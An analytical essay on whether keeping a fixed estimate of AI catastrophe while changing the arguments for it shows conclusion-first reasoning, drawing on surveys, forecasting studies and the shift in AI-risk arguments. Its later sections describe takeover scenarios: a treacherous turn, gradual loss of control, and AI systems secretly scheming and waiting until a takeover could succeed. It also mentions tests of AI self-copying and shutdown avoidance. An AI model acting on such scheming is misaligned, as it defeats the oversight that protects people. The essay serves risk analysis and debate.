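# Fixed estimates of AI catastrophe and changing arguments: a test for conclusion-first reasoning

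## What the test claims and where it comes from

People who build or study artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it ends in catastrophe, which they call p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Some of them keep the same estimate for years while their arguments for it change, which raises the suspicion that the estimate never depended on the arguments.

In 2014 Ruth, who works on AI policy, gives a 30% chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something about as bad, before 2100. Her reason is that a single AI system will leap far ahead of every human and every other system within days, then pursue a crudely specified goal at everyone's expense. By 2020 she no longer expects the leap but still says 30%, now because competition will push companies and governments to hand decisions to AI systems until nobody can take them back. By 2026 she thinks governments would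 stop that in time, but she keeps her estimate at 30% because she worries that a small group will use AI to design a pandemic.

The test turns the suspicion about Ruth into an argument:

1. If the 2014 argument had been the basis of Ruth's 30%, losing it would have moved the 30%.
2. Ruth lost the argument, and the 30% did not move.
3. So the argument was not the basis.

The same three lines apply to the change between 2020 and 2026. They also apply to someone who says 1% in 2014 because human-level AI is centuries away, and 1% in 2026 because AI systems have turned out to be obedient. The logic is valid, so anyone who accepts the two premises has to accept line 3. The problems are in the premises and in what people infer from line 3.

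Estimates do sometimes change when the reasoning behind them changes, as they should under the test. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) tried to lay out every assumption behind his estimate. About a year later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, he attributed most of the increase to a change of method. He had been heavily discounting his own model's output and had come to think the discount was completely wrong.

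### The terms

Ruth's 30% is a credence, meaning the probability a person gives to a claim. A p(doom) is a credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, but the exact event, date and conditions vary widely between speakers. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, puts human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, gives 10% to 20% for extinction with no date. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives 25% for things going "really, really badly". Ruth's case is artificially simple because she names one event and one date and sticks to them.

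A stated argument is the argument a person gives publicly for a credence. The basis is whatever actually sustains the credence, whether reasons or other causes. Philosophers have studied how the two can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* distinguishes the reasons for which someone holds a belief from good reasons that the person merely has. One of its examples, taken from Lehrer, is a superstitious lawyer whose client is accused of eight murders. The lawyer reads in the cards that the client did not commit the eighth, and believes it. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows the client is innocent of that murder. He can see that the reasoning is good, but the case is so grisly, and he so badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found, that only the cards can convince him. If a journalist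 asked for his reasons, he might well give the reasoning, which would then be his stated argument, while the cards remained the basis.

The premise that losing the basis for an estimate would have changed the estimate is close to a theory of what a basis is. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a dispositional account, on which a belief rests on a reason, roughly, if and only if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. The premise almost follows from that account. On the rival causal account, a reason has to cause or sustain the belief, and the premise can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the centre, where either the corner legs or the centre leg alone would hold the table up. Someone with two reasons like that bases the belief on both, and can lose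 either one without changing her mind.

So the test needs a condition that the three lines leave out, namely that Ruth had nothing else capable of holding up the 30% when the first argument went. (A probability is less forgiving here than an all-or-nothing belief. If two separate routes to catastrophe make up the 30%, closing one of them ought to take something off.)

Conclusion-first reasoning means settling on a conclusion before weighing the arguments, then looking for arguments that support it. People hope the test can detect this habit.

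### Yudkowsky's bottom line

*The Bottom Line* (2007), the older of the two sources, is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety as a field. The essay describes two sealed boxes at an auction, one of which contains a diamond. Various signs are evidence of which box it is, such as a blue stamp that is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The two owners bid to hire a clever arguer, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a blank sheet that box B contains the diamond, then fills in the lines above with every sign that favours B and none that favours A. A curious inquirer instead lists all the signs on both boxes, works out what they imply, and then writes at the bottom of her sheet that box B has the diamond with 85% probability.

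Once the arguer has written his conclusion, the arguments he adds above it can't change how well it correlates with the diamond's location, however good they sound. His conclusion depended only on which owner paid more, whereas the inquirer's figure depended on the signs. Yudkowsky thinks the same thing happens within one person's thinking. A driver who hears the brakes squeal and dreads the bill starts looking for reasons why the car might not need fixing. The driver is in effect following a rule of never repairing anything expensive, and whether the driver survives depends on how good that rule is.

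The arguer's conclusion may still be some evidence of where the diamond is. Yudkowsky notes that owners who believe they have a good case may be keener to hire an advertiser, in which case the conclusion they pay for would be weakly correlated with the diamond's location. How much evidence a conclusion written first provides therefore depends on what led the person to write it.

Yudkowsky closes *The Bottom Line* by calling the idea a caution for the reader's own thinking, and warns against making it a "Fully General Counterargument" to whatever conclusions the reader dislikes. A commenter asked what would count as evidence that an author had written the conclusion first. Yudkowsky granted that this matters when reading someone else's article, but said his main point was about the evidence people should draw from their own conclusions. Another commenter thought real cases were usually mixed: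 someone tentatively writes down 65, an unbiased weighing would have given 45, and working through the argument lowers the figure to 55.

The test is one way to get evidence of whether Ruth started from her conclusion. Since nobody can observe how she reached it, the test is to see whether her estimate changes when she drops the arguments for it. Her estimate doesn't change at all, which makes her a more extreme case than the person who ends up at 55.

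### Garfinkel's justification drift

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, gave a talk in London in 2018 called *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* He spoke to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good, and who were becoming more interested in AI. He asked whether the reasons that first drew the movement to AI were still good ones, and told his listeners to watch for "justification drift", in which the community's interest in AI stays constant but the reasons people give for it change. He called this a potential "check engine light", or at least a trigger for being especially self-critical, because it may indicate motivated reasoning (reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants).

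He had specific reasons to worry about this community. AI is fun to talk about, and interest in it had become part of the movement's culture. Sceptical AI researchers rarely wrote out where they disagreed. And people who try to influence the very long run must wait a very long time to find out whether they succeeded. In these conditions, the group's views could drift some way from the evidence before anything corrected them.

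Garfinkel offered the idea of justification drift as a prompt for self-criticism and did not claim to have proved bias in anyone. When an audience member asked whether he had seen any drift, he said that he had, to some extent, including in himself. He had come to the subject through fear of catastrophic accidents, and now gave relatively more weight to AI as a source of political instability. He said this shift might have been sensible but was still something of a warning sign. The phrase was soon used to criticise someone else's reasoning. In the online discussion of the talk, one commenter suspected another of dropping two premises that writers usually treat as essential to the case for AI doom, and remarked that this sounded a bit like justification drift.

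Garfinkel was also talking about a community's interest, which is a different quantity from Ruth's 30%. Interest shows up in attention, careers and grants, and it can hold steady while the community's probability estimates change. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he said that his credence in an existential safety failure had fallen by roughly an order of magnitude because he no longer found the classic arguments convincing. His concern about other routes had risen, but not by enough to make up the difference. He still thought AI was among the best things to work on, partly because so few people were doing it. Judged by his interest alone, he would have started to look suspicious under Ruth's test, but his credence changed as the test requires.

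A community's reasons can also change without any member changing their mind, because newcomers bring their own arguments. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo (2019) was struck by how much attendees' reasons varied at a conference, and counted at least six distinct arguments. He gave much the same warning as Garfinkel, for the field as a whole, but called the proliferation only weak evidence against the arguments' quality. As a counterpoint, he gave an example that he credits to Beth Barnes. Before nuclear weapons existed, a worried person could have said that someone might use them deliberately or set them off by accident, that they might start a far larger chain reaction than anyone expected, or that they might destabilise politics. Members of an anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s might have disagreed about which of these dangers mattered, but their overall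 concern would still have been perfectly reasonable.

Critics of AI safety sometimes make a related complaint. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who have an obvious stake in the matter as founders of the AI company Mechanize, object that when people tell them their work will destroy the world, "there is no standard argument to respond to". Their objection is about many people giving different arguments at one time, and each of those people could have sincerely held a single argument for a decade.

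Yudkowsky meant his idea for people to use on themselves, and Garfinkel meant his for a movement's priorities, so applying the test to Ruth extends both beyond their intended uses.

### A bad basis and a false conclusion

People can use the test to support three quite different claims about someone like Ruth:

- Her stated argument was not the basis of her credence.
- She reasons from motive, because she wants the conclusion to be true or wants something that comes with holding it.
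- Her conclusion is false. (A 30% credence is not strictly true or false, so this has to mean that the real evidence supports a figure far from 30%.)

Line 3 of the test is that the 2014 argument was not the basis for Ruth's 30%. Accusing her of motivated reasoning goes well beyond that, because a motive is only one possible explanation for the estimate. She may have been deferring to colleagues she respects, or she may have had a general sense that powerful new technologies go badly. She may also never have worked the 30% out from anything. Axios writes that inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and a number like that doesn't depend on any particular argument. These explanations don't flatter Ruth, who presented the arguments as her reasons, but none of them is motivated reasoning. Experiments on rationalisation bear on which explanation is likeliest,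 but we can't tell which is right from the unchanged estimate alone.

Even if Ruth does reason from motive, that does not mean her conclusion is false. The chance of a catastrophe depends on AI systems and the people who build and use them, not on why Ruth believes in one. The lawyer holds his belief because of the cards, yet his client is innocent of the eighth murder. Yudkowsky makes the same point by noting that if the cleverest arguer in the world says the Sun is shining, it is probably still daytime. In the 2020 interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel compared the classic AI risk arguments to a published proof in which a reader finds a dubious assumption and some missing steps. The reader no longer has a tight argument for the theorem, but would be wrong to announce that it is false, because somebody may be able to replace the assumption or fill in the steps.

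If an onlooker believed in a 30% chance of catastrophe only because Ruth did, and he learns that her estimate stays the same when her arguments change, he should rely on it less. His own estimate should move back towards what it would have been without her, which might be 3% or 60%. He has no more reason to think that AI is safe than he would have to think it dangerous after finding the same pattern in the 1% sceptic.

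### Ruth's possible replies

Ruth could answer the test in three main ways. She could appeal to tacit evidence, meaning information that shaped her judgement but that she had not put into words or could not. This would concede that her stated argument was not the basis for her judgement, while denying that a motive was. She could say that she had independent reasons from the start, which did not depend on the same assumption, so the dangers of competition and misuse would remain even if she gave up the sudden leap. Or she could claim robustness, meaning that her conclusion survives changes to particular premises or methods, so giving up the leap should not have moved her far.

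## Establishing that a credence has stayed fixed

Ruth needs one of these replies only if her credence stayed at 30%, and two identical numbers alone don't show that. Her 2014 and 2026 figures express the same credence only if they concern the same event, with the same deadline and under the same conditions. Ruth keeps all of these constant, though real people rarely do.

### The event, the deadline and the conditions

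"Catastrophe" covers a huge range of outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of risk from AI. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing an outcome that severe between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. One of these experts could, without contradiction, put the chance of human extinction over the same years at one in ten thousand. If she said in 2016 that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, and now gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in this weaker sense, her view has changed enormously even though her number is the same.

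Even professionals can misstate what an estimate refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a panel of experts who make repeated forecasts about AI. One question asked them what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as an ordinary probability, then corrected the wording after outside criticism.

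Deadlines make estimates at least as hard to compare. Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction had no deadline. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He could hold both views at once, so the two figures can't show whether his credence changed. A phrase like "within the next decade" also covers different years depending on when it is used. Someone who gives the same figure in 2016 and 2026 is estimating the risk up to 2026 the first time and up to 2036 the second.

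A distant fixed date avoids that problem but can hide a change in timing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how people who fear a takeover by AI used to place the most extreme danger perhaps a decade away, and now place it in the next few years. Ruth could have shared in that whole shift and still said 30% before 2100, because both dates fall inside her window. (Her window has also shrunk. If she had assumed the same risk every year from 2014 to 2100, twelve years without a catastrophe should have brought her 30% down to about 26%. She probably never expected much of the risk to fall in those years, though.)

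Some estimates also come with conditions. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70%, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, without giving a time horizon. If governments imposed strict rules tomorrow, Williams could go on saying 70%, because his figure only applies to a world without them, though he would presumably feel much safer. Low estimates can also depend on unstated conditions. In the comments on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, one reader suspects that some optimistic forecasters already assume governments will ban or curb the technology. Such a forecaster might agree with Williams about the risk if governments did neither.

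### When both parts of an estimate move

The condition that matters most for the test is whether anyone builds advanced AI at all. Many people reach their p(doom) in two steps. They ask how likely it is that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can match people at most intellectual work, and then how likely it is that AGI leads to catastrophe:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI by the date) × P(catastrophe given AGI)

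The result is an unconditional p(doom). The last factor is a conditional p(doom), because it takes for granted that AGI arrives by the date.

Suppose that in 2016 an engineer gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2050, and gives catastrophe a 50% chance if it does. His unconditional estimate of catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. By 2026 progress has been much faster than he expected, but AI systems have also been easier to control than he feared. He now gives AGI a 50% chance and catastrophe a 20% chance if AGI arrives, so his unconditional estimate is still 10%, although he has changed his mind about two important things. If he used to argue that AGI would be uncontrollable and has since dropped that argument, he was right to cut his conditional estimate from 50% to 20%.

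The same can happen to a sceptic who stays at 1%, first arguing that AI is far off and later that it is obedient. In 2014 he might have given AGI a 2% chance before 2100, and catastrophe a 50% chance if it came. If he now thinks AGI before 2100 is nearly certain, his 1% implies that the chance of catastrophe if AGI comes is only about 1%. That conditional estimate has fallen fifty-fold while his overall estimate stayed the same. He has changed his mind, though it is fair to ask whether he had good enough reasons for such a large drop.

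The formula leaves out catastrophes that don't require AGI. Including them means adding the chance that AGI does not arrive by the date, multiplied by the chance of an AI catastrophe without it. Ruth's third argument, about a small group designing a pandemic, may be about such a catastrophe, since an AI system well short of AGI might be enough.

People also define AGI differently, and small differences in definition can change a forecast a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey in which researchers' median dates differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about "full automation of labor" or high-level machine intelligence. Someone who switches between these definitions without saying so could halve or double his first factor without learning anything new about AI.

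An unchanged overall estimate still shouldn't be too easy to excuse, because people can always come up with factors that happened to cancel. This explanation is much more convincing if the person stated both factors at the time, as the engineer could have done in 2016.

### Barnett and Baker

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize and Garrett Baker argued about this distinction in 2025 on the online forum LessWrong. They were discussing estimates that had risen rather than stayed fixed, but the arithmetic is the same.

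Barnett was responding to the observation that a nineteenth-century text had anticipated modern fears about AI. He argued that if people could foresee the core worry that early, technical facts about deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, can't be what makes people think doom is *likely*. He suggested asking what probability of doom someone would have reached using only abstract reasoning available in the nineteenth century. If they would have reached 5%, and seeing deep learning raises that to 95%, then deep learning is the main source of their concern. It isn't the main source if abstract reasoning alone would have taken them to 95%.

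Baker objected that p(doom) differs from p(doom | AGI soon), where the bar means "given", and that someone's reasons for each can be different. A person might have had a high p(doom | AGI soon) for decades, based on arguments that don't involve deep learning. Rising AI benchmark scores would then raise their p(AGI soon), and therefore their p(doom). Barnett replied that expecting AGI soon doesn't by itself justify a high p(doom). It was always reasonable to expect AGI eventually, and nobody should become more pessimistic just because time passes. He thought that if short timelines do worry people more, it is probably because they expect AGI to come from a riskier method than slower development would have produced.

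Who is right depends largely on whether p(doom) has a deadline. Suppose someone is sure AGI will arrive eventually and thinks it has a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe whenever it does. If her chance of AGI by 2050 rises from 20% to 80%, her p(doom) by 2050 should rise from 18% to 72%, as Baker would say. Her p(doom) with no deadline should stay at 90%, which fits what Barnett says.

Baker's point can hold without a deadline if early AGI is more dangerous than late AGI. If early AGI has a 90% chance of catastrophe and late AGI has a 30% chance, then raising the probability of early AGI from 20% to 80% raises the overall estimate from 42% to 78%. Barnett's reply would cover this if all the extra danger came from the method. But it could also come from having less time to prepare, which would be a problem with any method.

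When someone's overall estimate has not moved, we should therefore check whether the factor that the abandoned argument supported has changed. Ruth's argument about a sudden leap was a reason to think advanced AI would be dangerous, so giving it up should have lowered her probability of catastrophe given AGI. If she had meanwhile come to expect AGI much sooner, her total might legitimately have stayed at 30%.

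### Round numbers, vague words and old answers

Even when the event, deadline and conditions all match, people rarely report their credences precisely enough to show a modest change. Someone who rounds to the nearest 10% will say 30% whether her credence is 26% or 34%, although the odds at 34% are nearly one and a half times those at 26%. Rounding can hide much larger changes at the bottom of the scale. "Under 1%" covers both 0.9% and 0.001%, so a sceptic could cut his estimate by a factor of 900 without changing his answer. Robins's figures of 2.76% and 17.42% may look absurdly precise, but they are clearly different from each other.

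Some surveys ask for a range instead of an exact probability, which can hide changes in a person's estimate. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), members of an audience at Harvard chose a range for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, and the median answer before the event was 40–60%. Someone who moved from 41% to 59% during the event would have chosen the same range both times. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), AI researchers judged how likely it was that an argument for an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in AI progress, was broadly correct. The lowest answer, "quite unlikely", covered 0% to 20%.

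Verbal estimates with no scale are even harder to compare over time. In September, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as reported by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. By November, Mother Jones was quoting him on a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people, or someone overthrows the government. The test can't be run on these two statements because they describe different events, and because he may have become more worried in between or may use "reasonable" and "meaningful" interchangeably.

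People also repeat figures from memory. Interviewers repeatedly ask people with a public p(doom) for their figure, and the easiest answer is the one they gave last time. If Ruth gave her 2026 figure this way, it mostly shows that she remembers what she said in 2014. One remedy is to ask her questions she has no ready answer to, such as the chance of catastrophe by 2050 or the chance given AGI by 2040, and check whether her answers are consistent with 30%. If they aren't, it isn't clear that she has a settled credence. Hinton said of his own 10% that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

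### Why a steady median does not mean steady people

Garfinkel's warning was about a community, and the obvious way to check whether a community's credence has stayed fixed is to repeat a survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* comes from the longest-running series of such surveys. The project, led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish at top AI venues. It did so in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and published the results of the last wave only in September 2026. The surveys also ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

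| Wave | Respondents | Median year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | Bad outcome in the question | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | HLMI's long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| | | | Inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 10% |
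| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | AI advances cause the same | 5% |
| | | | Inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 10% |
| | | | AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | AI advances cause the same | 10% |

The 2016 probability comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and the 2022 and 2023 probabilities come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2024 probability and all the HLMI dates come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio.

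The 5% figures from 2016, 2022 and 2023 don't show that AI researchers kept a fixed credence for seven years. The 2016 question was about the effects of HLMI, so it assumed HLMI would arrive, while the later questions in the table were about AI advances in general. AI Impacts also repeated the 2016 question in 2022, and the median was again 5%. That comparison is cleaner, but it is still between different groups of people. The 2024 wave, for instance, went to people who had published at any of six venues in 2023, and about 10% of those invited responded. Because new researchers join the field and others stop publishing, the median can stay the same without anyone holding the same view throughout.

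The median could also stay the same while individual answers changed, even if everyone took part every time. If three researchers say 1%, 5% and 25% one year and 25%, 5% and 1% the next, the median is 5% in both years, but two of the three have changed their minds drastically. The real answers vary widely enough for this to happen. In the 2024 wave, as Hanania notes, the 25th percentile was 1% and the 75th was 25%. A set of medians also may not describe anyone's view. The 2016 question asked researchers to divide 100% among five kinds of outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad. The medians were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, which add up to only 80%.

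The median's jump from 5% to 10% in 2024 needs the same caution. In 2022 and 2023, asking about a loss of control instead of AI advances in general was enough to double the median, even though extinction through loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Different people answered the two versions, so no researcher had to contradict himself. Between the 2023 and 2024 waves, the median for the general question also doubled, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents across the three versions in 2024 gave a figure of 10% or more, so the median only just reached 10%. If people favour round answers like 5% and 10%, a median can double because a few of them switch, and it can stay fixed even when a great many change their minds.

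Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' median date for HLMI moved twelve years earlier, while the mean and median answers to the general extinction question hardly changed. That question had no deadline, so expecting HLMI sooner need not have changed their answers much, as Barnett argued against Baker. The same stability would look odd in someone whose p(doom) had a near deadline.

### How common fixed credences are

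If most people's estimates rarely change, we learn little about Ruth in particular from the fact that hers has stayed the same. The best evidence on how often estimates change comes from two studies in which people who disagreed about AI risk tried to persuade each other.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Their skill may or may not carry over to AI. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a span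 of a few years, the figures were about 12% and 2%. The organisers were puzzled that the participants had not converged after months of debate, despite their incentives to persuade one another.

The Forecasting Research Institute followed this up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes 22 participants in two camps. The "concerned" camp, all experts, gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical camp, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither camp moved substantially towards the other during the study.

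The researchers found moderate evidence that the participants were really listening. They also tested whether the camps disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years, by searching for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would report that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the camps.

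The researchers traced more of the disagreement to long-run expectations, such as how soon AI will far surpass people, how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, and how well society will respond. They also found some support for a deeper difference in worldview. When they extended the deadline to a thousand years and broadened the event to include large falls in population or wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned camp's was 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) drew attention to this result, since it means that some people who look like sceptics about this century see a real chance of catastrophe later.

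The collaboration's method also suggests checking an unmoved credence by asking people beforehand what would change it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* data page gives the example of Eve, who has a p(doom) of 3% and sees a 15% chance that a cyberattack kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030. She says that her p(doom) would still be 3% if the attack happened. If it happens and she stays at 3%, she is doing what she said she would, and a critic has to argue that she was wrong to think the attack irrelevant to her p(doom).

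*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a peer-reviewed account of the collaboration, has the phrase "the limits of adversarial collaboration" in its subtitle. A more recent study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, gives a small example of how people can see the same news and still disagree. When Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model, forecasters who expected early government restrictions on AI took this as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected late restrictions argued that when companies restrain themselves, governments have less need to step in.

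People in both camps barely change their estimates, so a fixed credence is weak evidence of anything particular to the person who holds it. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of conclusion-first reasoners would keep their estimates fixed over some period, and that 80% of everyone else would too. If we initially thought Ruth was equally likely to be in either group, learning that her estimate had stayed fixed would raise the probability that she reasons from her conclusion from 50% to only 53%.

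But the two studies don't quite measure what the test is about. They lasted months, whereas Ruth's record covers twelve years. They mainly compare group medians, which can hide individual changes, as they can in the AI Impacts surveys. And the participants heard their opponents' arguments, which they could reject, while Ruth gave up arguments of her own. People who reject a critic's argument might still change their estimates a lot when they decide that their own main argument has failed. A better study would follow the same people for years and record which arguments they still accepted each time they gave an estimate.

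A fixed credence also stands out more when other people are changing theirs. In late 2026, Mother Jones reports, some observers who used to be sceptical of the more extreme warnings have partly changed their minds. Someone who stays at 1% through such a period is more unusual than someone who stayed at 1% through the summer of 2022, though not necessarily less reasonable.

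## Deciding whether an argument was replaced or only revised

The second line of the test is that Ruth stopped believing her 2014 argument. Her unchanged 30% counts against her only if she did, and people often change how they argue while still believing their earlier arguments. They reword an argument, get bored of making it, or find a better one.

To tell whether an argument was replaced or only revised, we can write the old and new arguments as lists of premises. The first argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is a good example. Its premises are that people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, that people won't work out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and that these systems will be competent enough to gain the power to achieve their goals. Its conclusion is that AI systems will control most of the future and direct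 it in ways that are bad for people.

Comparing the two lists shows which old premises Ruth kept or dropped and which new ones she added. Her reason for dropping a premise also matters, because she may have decided it was false or may have stopped needing it. A commenter on Ngo's essay gave an example of an unneeded premise. If an AI system needs 500 cognitive abilities to take over the world, its builders probably can't supply them all, so anyone worried about a takeover has to assume that the system will improve itself. If five abilities are enough, people could build them directly, and the worry no longer depends on self-improvement. Someone who drops a premise because she no longer needs it has a stronger argument than before and no reason to lower her credence.

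The last step is to ask whether the new argument still works if the failed premise is false. Ngo put a similar question to Wei Dai, an early advocate of AI safety who had listed many separate ways AI could go badly. He asked how hard Dai had tried to imagine each argument on the assumption that the others were wrong. Ngo suspected that the few arguments people had explored in detail made the rest look more credible than they were. Dai replied that he had written many of his arguments with that situation in mind, and Ngo withdrew the question. If Dai's arguments had failed this check, they would still have depended on the premises he was supposed to assume were false.

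There are five possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What the person does | Has she lost an argument? |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Keeps every premise, but states one more precisely or splits it into parts | No |
| Repair of one premise | Drops a premise and puts another in its place to do the same work | Partly |
| Change of emphasis | Accepts the same arguments as before, but leads with a different one | No |
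| Addition | Keeps the old argument and adopts another alongside it | No |
| Replacement | Drops the old argument and adopts one that rests on different premises | Yes |

Ruth's 2014 argument depended on a sudden leap and a system with a crudely specified goal. Her 2020 argument depended on competition, an irreversible handover of decisions, and an unstated premise that the systems would decide badly for people. That last premise overlaps a little with her old one about goals. The 2020 argument works without any leap, so I would call it a replacement, though someone who gave the overlap more weight could call it a very extensive revision. Her 2026 argument about a pandemic has no such overlap, because the AI system in it does exactly what its users want. The sceptic who stays at 1% while moving from "AI is centuries away" to "AI is obedient" has also replaced his argument.

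### From a sudden jump to a slow loss of control

The best-documented real case is a change in the arguments of the AI safety field as a whole. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He finds three features in Bostrom's argument: the danger comes from misalignment, meaning that an AI system's goals differ from what people want; AI capabilities are likely to jump suddenly instead of improving gradually; and the likely result is an existential catastrophe.

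According to Adamczewski, three steps in the argument depend on the jump. It lets a single system gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to overpower everyone else. It prevents people from solving misalignment by trial and error. And it makes a "treacherous turn" likely, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. If progress were gradual, weaker systems would presumably try to deceive people first, and some would get caught.

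Readers disagree even about what Bostrom's premises were. In an online discussion of who finds the case for AI risk persuasive, a commenter called ofer did not recall Bostrom relying on a jump. He remembered a claim that progress would be extremely fast once AI could do everything humans can, and asked how Bostrom's points about AI goals depended on one project pulling ahead. A more sceptical commenter replied that Bostrom gave one chapter to worlds with several powerful AI systems and the rest to worlds where one team takes control. Both said they hadn't read or listened to the book for a while. The sceptic seems to me more convincing on the point that matters here. Bostrom's points about goals can stand without a jump, but he also wanted to show that humanity gets no second chance, and that is much harder to show if progress is gradual.

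Paul Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the jump from the argument and kept misalignment. In Christiano's version, as Ngo describes it in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, AI systems become the dominant economic actors soon after they reach human level. Companies and countries that slow down to align their systems lose out to those that don't. The systems' decisions become too complex for people to understand or correct, and eventually AI systems that don't prioritise human values control most of the world's resources. One reader of Adamczewski's analysis observed that this argument depends on how far AI systems are ahead of people, whereas a decisive strategic advantage depends on how far the leading system is ahead of the next one.

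Christiano and Grace revise one premise. They keep the claim that AI systems will have the wrong goals, but replace the sudden jump in capability with the claim that people will fail to correct those goals while the systems are still weak. The new claim needs its own defence. Adamczewski argues that gradual progress gives people time to gain experience with each level of capability, see small accidents and fix their causes. The same reader was not satisfied with this, because an early system might be visibly misaligned and hard to fix, yet useful enough that people keep it. Another commenter was fairly confident that a 200-year transition would be slow enough, but grew less sure as he considered faster ones. He imagined decades of worsening accidents in which some countries ban AI research and others speed it up, each convinced that its own response is the safe one.

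The repair removes an important premise, that AI progress will jump. The essay *Continuity assumptions* traces many disagreements about AI safety to differences over whether progress will be continuous. Researchers who doubt that there will be a jump also tend to be less worried. The newsletter issue *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* summarises conversations with four optimistic researchers, including Christiano. They generally thought discontinuities relatively unlikely and the traditional arguments unconvincing, and they expected the problem to become easier once there was more evidence about powerful AI. Because the interviewers picked these four for their optimism, the conversations can't show how the two views are related across the field, but they do show that someone can give up the premise of a jump without keeping a high estimate of the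 risk.

How firmly people believed in the jump also matters. One commenter had the impression that many people whose concern rested on a jump had always thought it less than 50% likely, and worried because even a small chance of catastrophe is worth preventing. If such a person lowers her estimate of the chance of a jump from 30% to 5%, she has mostly given up a premise she never fully accepted. Recording a probability for each premise, instead of marking it "kept" or "dropped", would show this change.

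*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* makes a smaller revision ("FOOM" is slang for an AI system improving itself at explosive speed). It responds to critics such as the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who object that the case for doom tacitly assumes a sharp threshold between superintelligent AI and other AI. It argues that capabilities can grow smoothly while the danger arrives all at once. Several generations of AI systems might secretly want to take over but do nothing because they would fail, until a slightly better one could succeed. This replaces the assumed jump in capabilities with a threshold at which a takeover would succeed, and leaves the rest of Bostrom's argument unchanged. The argument loses very little from this change, provided that training can miss the scheming in all the earlier generations.

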